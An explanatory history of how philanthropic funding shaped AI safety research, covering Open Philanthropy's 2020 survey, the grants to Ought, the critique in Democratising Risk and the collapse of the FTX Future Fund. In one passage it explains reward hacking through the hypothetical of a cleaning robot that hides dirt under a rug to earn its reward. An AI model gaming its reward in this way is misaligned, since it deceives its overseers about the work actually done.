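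The Blackpool hotel took the opposite approach to vetting, because housing someone cost so little that a mistake hardly mattered. The cost of one company researcher would have covered 40 residents. People with no track record could study there until they had something to show a funder. But they still needed money for everything else, and people with families or expensive visa problems could not easily move in. In March 2019 the hotel was asking the movement for money to stay open.

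AI companies offered much more money and a normal career. A safety researcher who left a non-profit for DeepMind or OpenAI gained access to large computers and a chance to influence systems that people would use. The non-profit lost somebody who could have supervised its beginners, so the industry's hiring probably worsened the shortage of managers elsewhere. The company jobs were also hard to get. The commenter who joined the Oxford programme had also spent 175 hours studying machine learning, partly to apply for OpenAI's fellowship, and was rejected after waiting more than six months.

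Apart from company jobs, all of these routes were temporary. Someone could spend a year in Blackpool, another on a grant and two at Oxford, and reach 30 with good work to show but no permanent post. People who could accept that tended to be young, with savings or parents to fall back on and the right to work where the jobs were. Roughly 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's applicants in 2018 said they would need a visa to work in the United States.

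### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how people came to do the work it cared about so that it could fund more of whatever had helped them. From September to November 2020, it surveyed people who were working on long-term priorities or planned to. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most were people its staff or advisers knew and considered especially promising.

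Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to fill in a questionnaire that probably took three hours, offered each of them $200, and got 217 replies. The advisers had mainly recommended people whose prospects seemed much better than in mid-2017. As a rough standard, they asked themselves whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop someone from being barred from the field for life. Although $150,000 was a minimum, it looks oddly low compared with the $450,000 at which a typical leader had valued three years of a junior employee's work.

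According to Open Philanthropy, 39 per cent of the respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

Respondents first described, in their own words, what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Each could name up to four factors, and together they listed 867. Slightly less than half of these were clearly connected to effective altruism or related ideas. The rest included supportive families and an altruistic temperament. Respondents then rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", and finally named the three that had helped them most.

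On several measures, the strongest influences were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. When Rose also counted direct contact with particular people, organisations got about 40 per cent of the credit and individuals about 30 per cent. No single influence dominated. The best of the 34 efforts scored about 40 times as high as the worst, whereas Open Philanthropy had thought before the survey that a few might prove more than 100 times as important as the others. Groups associated with Less Wrong and its ideas about rationality drew more negative ratings than the rest, even where their overall effect seemed good.

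The three organisations at the top had all received large grants from Open Philanthropy, which suggests that its money influenced careers mostly indirectly, by paying for advice, conferences and places to work. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a separate survey that anyone could answer, gives some support to the result for 80,000 Hours. In it, 37.1 per cent of respondents named the 80,000 Hours website among their largest influences, just behind personal contacts at 38.7 per cent. GiveWell came third, with 32.1 per cent, probably because many more of those respondents cared about global poverty.

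The popularity of 80,000 Hours among people who entered the field is still poor evidence that it caused them to enter. If, for example, 300 of 1,000 students interested in AI risk read the website, and a fifth of both readers and non-readers end up working on the problem, the field gains 200 people, 60 of them readers. Those 60 may sincerely say that the website changed their lives, even though readers were no more likely than the other students to enter the field. A funder that surveys only the 200 would miss the 240 readers who did something else.

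Rose acknowledged that the data mostly came from success stories and would miss people whom the movement had put off. Open Philanthropy's advisers, some of whom worked for organisations on the list, chose as respondents the people they thought most promising. An organisation could therefore score well by bringing people to the advisers' attention without making them any more useful. Open Philanthropy also gave extra weight to the respondents whose careers it valued most, which raised OpenAI in the rankings because its employees tended to get high weights and to rate their employer well.

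Open Philanthropy could also see who had given each answer. Many respondents worked for its grantees or might apply to it for money, which gave them a reason to be polite. Open Philanthropy advised readers to more or less ignore its own place in the ranking, partly because it had run the survey and partly because it couldn't tell whether respondents were crediting it for the other organisations it funded.

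Open Philanthropy would have had a much better idea of how many careers its money had changed if it had followed up on the applicants it rejected. It had turned down more than 170 doctoral students for its first AI Fellowship, and more than 50 candidates for analyst jobs who had done nearly as well on its tests as the five it hired. A few years later, it could have checked how many of them were working on existential risk anyway, and compared those it had narrowly rejected with those it had narrowly accepted.

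## How the money shaped projects and research

Funders influenced what people worked on as well as whether they could afford to do the work. They chose among proposals, gave researchers reasons to write some kinds of proposals rather than others, and kept some institutions going long enough to train successors. Their choices among proposals are the easiest of these influences to study because grant databases list them, but nobody keeps a list of the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

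### Choosing, prompting and sustaining

The 2015 competition is good evidence that funders' choices mattered. Roughly eight projects were funded only because Open Philanthropy added money, and most went fairly well at first, so a smaller budget would probably have lost useful work. But funders can choose only from what people propose. Peter Favaloro, who later made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had too few grantmakers. Yet when the team looked for grants it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to fund.

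The wording of a call for proposals affects what people write. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call was broad, so researchers could easily relabel old work to fit it. Its second call, on artificial general intelligence, attracted studies of races between research groups. Musk's money paid for both rounds, so the wording probably explains part of the difference, though AI had also advanced in the meantime.

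A funder can choose the question even more directly by offering a prize. In its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries that raised new considerations about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Entrants were free to disagree with Open Philanthropy, but they had to write about the subjects it had chosen.

Lasting support matters most to a group with no other income. Early in 2017, Farquhar noted on AI Impacts that small new groups working on AI strategy, including a Yale team studying the global politics of AI, mostly paid low salaries or none. The Yale team's leader, Allan Dafoe, moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant helped pay for AI work. By 2021 the governance group there could become independent. Most winners of the 2015 competition had no comparable support after their grants ended.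 But funders give long grants to people they expect to do well, so a group's survival doesn't prove that the money made the difference.

### From idealised agents to neural networks

Farquhar estimated that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI each did about half of the field's work in 2014. FHI mainly studied what he called macrostrategy, the broad question of how new technologies might affect humanity's future. MIRI worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoning and paid little attention to deep learning.

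| Kind of work | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of idealised agents | MIRI | MIRI, with a much larger budget |
| Broad strategy | Future of Humanity Institute | The same institute, and centres at Cambridge |
| Safety of machine-learning systems | Hardly any | DeepMind, OpenAI, and groups at Berkeley, Stanford and Montreal |
| Policy | Hardly any | Georgetown's CSET and the governance group at Oxford |
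| Forecasting | Occasional surveys | AI Impacts, Metaculus and private projects |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others, gave machine-learning researchers a way to work on the subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda of five problems. A cleaning robot, for example, might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases (a negative side effect), or sweep dirt under a rug to earn its reward for a clean floor (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision (scalable oversight). It has to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration), and if it was trained in an office, it should still behave safely in a factory (robustness to distributional shift). A graduate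 student could run experiments on any of these problems with an ordinary learning program, which was not true of most of MIRI's questions.

Donors deserve little credit for starting this change. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google or OpenAI, and few of 2015's philanthropic awards had gone to deep learning. Open Philanthropy's grants to Yoshua Bengio's and Percy Liang's groups came in 2017, when it was already widely clear in computer science that deep learning worked.

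MIRI's older, mathematical approach also received more money than ever, as the institute's budget more than tripled between 2016 and 2019. The approach still lost its central place in the field, probably because most newcomers had trained in machine learning and wanted to use it.

Beliefs about how quickly AI would progress also affected which research looked worthwhile. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a shift in power, beginning in 2015 and 2016, from MIRI's circle to a group around Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky. The newer group thought the technical problem was less intractable and expected AI to improve gradually. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn about slightly better systems by experimenting on today's. Those experiments could be nearly worthless if a system might leap from mediocre to superhuman, and theory worked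 out beforehand would be more valuable. Karnofsky led the largest funder, so his side had far more money.

The chapter overstates how quickly the money arrived. It counts the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI as a donation, though the non-profit received only a fraction of it. Its main claim about influence is better supported, because Open Philanthropy funded students, conferences, university groups and MIRI.

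At first, money wasn't the only reason industry research grew. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that training a language model less than a decade ago took only a handful of graphics processors, which a university laboratory could afford. Even so, OpenAI made the breakthrough in 2018. A donor could have paid academics to study the safety of such models then, but few people had reason to think the models would matter so much. The largest models became too expensive for universities only later.

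Money mattered more in policy. Farquhar had found that funding for non-technical work was falling behind, perhaps because nobody was sure how to train people for it. He suggested a master's or doctoral course. Two years later Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to a single policy centre. Progress in AI had made officials curious, but no company would have paid for independent advice on that scale.

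Forecasting matched the largest funder's needs even more closely. Karnofsky had justified his focus on AI with an estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, so better forecasts could change where hundreds of millions of dollars went.

### Ought

Ought was a new non-profit in 2018 that aimed to use machine learning to help people think. It studied factored cognition, which means dividing a hard question into pieces that different people can answer without seeing the whole. To judge whether a long contract is fair, for example, one person might check a single clause, another might compare two clauses, and a third might combine their answers. If this works, people could supervise a machine whose full reasoning is too long for anyone to read. The method may not work for questions that require one person to keep everything in mind.

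| Date | Funder | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | 1 to 3 years, together with Christiano's own grant |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | – |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,333,333 or $1,593,333 | – |

When Open Philanthropy recommended the 2018 grant to Ought, it expected Ought to hire up to three people. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy lists that grant as $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists it as $1,333,333. Another donor may have paid the $260,000 difference, as Ben Delo paid part of MIRI's grant that year.

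Ought had two institutional funders, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund's $50,000 would have covered only about 18 days of Ought's spending in 2019, so it couldn't have kept the staff employed if Open Philanthropy had lost interest. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, but he had also developed amplification, the idea behind much of Ought's research, and given Ought his own money. He may have been the best person to judge the project, but he wasn't detached from it.

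This support let Ought employ people to study how people divide up reasoning, an idea that had no product and belonged to no established discipline. Ought did not first have to persuade a research council that the work was computer science or psychology. It could not train the most advanced models itself. The 2019 grant averaged $500,000 a year, less than the cost of two company researchers on Farquhar's assumptions. Ought later used other people's language models to build Elicit, a research assistant, and so benefited from technical progress that its donors had not paid for. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

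### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

In early 2017 Farquhar considered the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute the main long-established centre for AI strategy apart from the Oxford group, though much smaller than that group. In 2019 the institute spent $250,000, a quarter of what Ought spent. CSET received $11 million in an average year, 44 times the institute's 2019 spending.

A budget of that size can pay for papers, such as the institute's study of the probability of nuclear war. Campos and Schiff cite a 2018 paper by its co-founder, Seth Baum, when they explain that people worried about AI's present harms share some goals with people worried about catastrophe. The institute couldn't have paid for a group of doctoral students, large experiments or a Washington office staffed by former officials. It might have closed if it had lost Gordon Irlam, a donor whose one gift had matched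 a year's spending.

Whether this was a failure of funding depends on how good the institute's work was, and Baum and Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund had disagreed about that. If Habryka's less favourable judgement was right, the institute stayed about as small as it should have. The outside review that Baum proposed might have settled the disagreement, at least for one application. Either way, Ought had an advantage the institute lacked, because Ought's central idea came from someone the largest funder already relied on.

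### The charge that donors narrowed the debate

The best-known criticism came from inside the institutes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. They described it as combining three beliefs: that becoming something more than human would be valuable (transhumanism), that people should maximise the total wellbeing in the universe (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the distant future can outweigh effects on people now alive (strong longtermism).

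They thought these beliefs affected what counted as a risk. As they read Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it died out in a nuclear war, but also if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology. Most people would not put those two futures in the same category.

Cremer and Kemp listed the field's donors, including Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Open Philanthropy. They calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI (not all of it about existential risk), $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other global catastrophic risks. They suggested that the techno-utopian view appealed to important funders, and gave Karnofsky's writing as an example. They also cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories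 that includes utilitarianism.

They compared citations to show how dominant the approach was. Two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 between them, while a 2018 paper proposing another way to classify the risks had 24. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect because Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had had longer to collect citations. Each of his papers averaged about 39 citations a year, compared with about 8 for the 2018 paper, so adjusting for age reduced the gap from more than forty times to about five.

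The money probably doesn't explain the approach's early influence either, because Bostrom published both papers before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. It seems more likely that his ideas attracted the donors, whose money then helped other people who held those ideas to build careers. This is still a concern, because a view can stay dominant after its rivals have become more convincing if hardly anyone can earn a living developing them.

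Cremer gave more direct evidence of pressure in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which reached its 28th version before publication. Some of them, often senior scholars, warned privately that criticising central figures might cost her and Kemp, or their institutions, money from effective altruist donors such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp did not know whether the warnings were justified. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, published in January 2023, Cremer still called existential-risk research a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

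In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four ways the wider community spread ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that people who met through these activities had formed an "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two of their concerns, the community's reliance on trust and reputation and a small group's large influence on policy. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

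In an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), Ahmed said computer science professors sometimes took grants to free themselves from teaching for a term, without asking about the ideas behind the money. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that included her paper, described the donors' money as a funnel that drew scientists and policy staff towards one ideology.

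These accounts explain how ideas could spread from a forum to a laboratory or a government office, but they are weaker evidence that money changed anyone's conclusions. A professor who takes such a grant may ignore the donor's philosophy, and a student who reads the forums may already agree with them. To tell whether funding changed people's views or went to people who already held them, researchers would have to compare grantees' views before and after funding with those of similar people who received none.

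### How funders and grantees answered

Several funders replied below Cremer's post. William MacAskill offered to fund detailed criticism, a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had given the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said it would consider paying for critiques of popular ideas. These assurances helped but couldn't remove the fear entirely. An applicant who loses a grant after criticising a funder often has no way to find out why, and people who depend on one funder may prefer not to test its promises.

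Other readers thought the paper drew hostility because it covered too much and asserted several points without arguing for them. One commenter agreed that punishing criticism of a dominant view is a sign of bad judgement, but thought funders could fairly turn down people who kept making poor arguments. However, a funder who holds the dominant view would then have to decide which arguments are poor.

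Open Philanthropy had good reason to ask whether a project addressed catastrophic risk, but less reason to expect applicants to share its view of when transformative AI would arrive. Similarly, an animal rights charity can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals, but it would learn much less from its grants if it also preferred applicants who agreed with its methods.

Apart from the Leverhulme Trust, few established research funders had shown much interest in existential risk, so many projects would probably not have happened without the concentrated funding. Researchers who depend on one large donor can still have a wider range of views than would exist in a field with hardly any researchers.

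Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies and let more people help decide on grants. The case against voting on grants is strongest for neglected problems, since a panel of citizens or computer scientists in 2012 would probably have given AI safety nothing. Knowledgeable funders could also recognise relabelled research that a general panel might have missed. But funders can spread decisions among several experts without requiring a majority, as the S-process does. The funders still choose those experts, though, which weakens the S-process as an answer to Cremer and Kemp.

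Grantees did disagree in public. Cremer, for example, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received millions from Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff describe long-running disputes over whether OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or add to it, and whether governments should halt the development of advanced AI. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. But much of this disagreement was about strategy, among people who agreed that catastrophe from AI was worth devoting their careers to. Cremer and Kemp questioned how the problem was defined, and there was much less paid work for people who wanted to do that.

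Campos and Schiff trace some of the uniformity to the rationalist culture that grew up around MIRI and Less Wrong. This helps explain why other scholars criticized AI safety as a "near-monoculture". The rationalist culture was years older than Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so more donors from the same circle would have made institutes more financially secure without doing much to widen the debate.

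### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the field appeared to gain a second very large donor when Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy, an existing funder in the field. By August the fund had awarded almost $19 million to named AI safety projects, nearly half of what effective altruist donors had given to AI in all of 2019.

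FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund dissolved. Grantees lost money they had been promised, and some had to return what they had already received. Repaying a grant is much worse than not having it renewed, because the recipient may have already spent the money on salaries. Few charities had planned for the possibility that a donor was giving away his customers' money.

A forum post written just after FTX's collapse, summarised by Longterm Wiki, estimated that effective altruism had relied on two sources for about 85 per cent of its funding, and that these depended on two or three volatile assets. Donors with no connection to FTX also lost money that year. Ether lost about two-thirds of its value in 2022, which reduced Tallinn's wealth. Shares in Facebook's parent company, which made up much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, fell by a similar proportion. A charity with grants from Tallinn,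 Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried would have looked well diversified, but all three donors lost wealth in the same year.

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI and biosecurity that November while it worked out how selective it now had to be. FTX's failure thus affected applicants who had never asked it for anything. Open Philanthropy later took over some of the Future Fund's role, and its 2023 contest was in spirit a successor to the fund's abandoned AI competition.

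The field recovered after FTX collapsed. When Ahmed began her research in 2022, she wondered what it would be worth if the community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 she thought the community had only grown. This recovery offers little reassurance about the years before 2020, because the field still had Open Philanthropy after it lost FTX. In 2019 Open Philanthropy supplied about three-quarters of the money, and nobody could have replaced it.

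MIRI was better protected than most in 2022 because it had sold its large 2021 cryptocurrency gift before prices fell. Neither the bankruptcy nor the drop in ether could reduce the proceeds.
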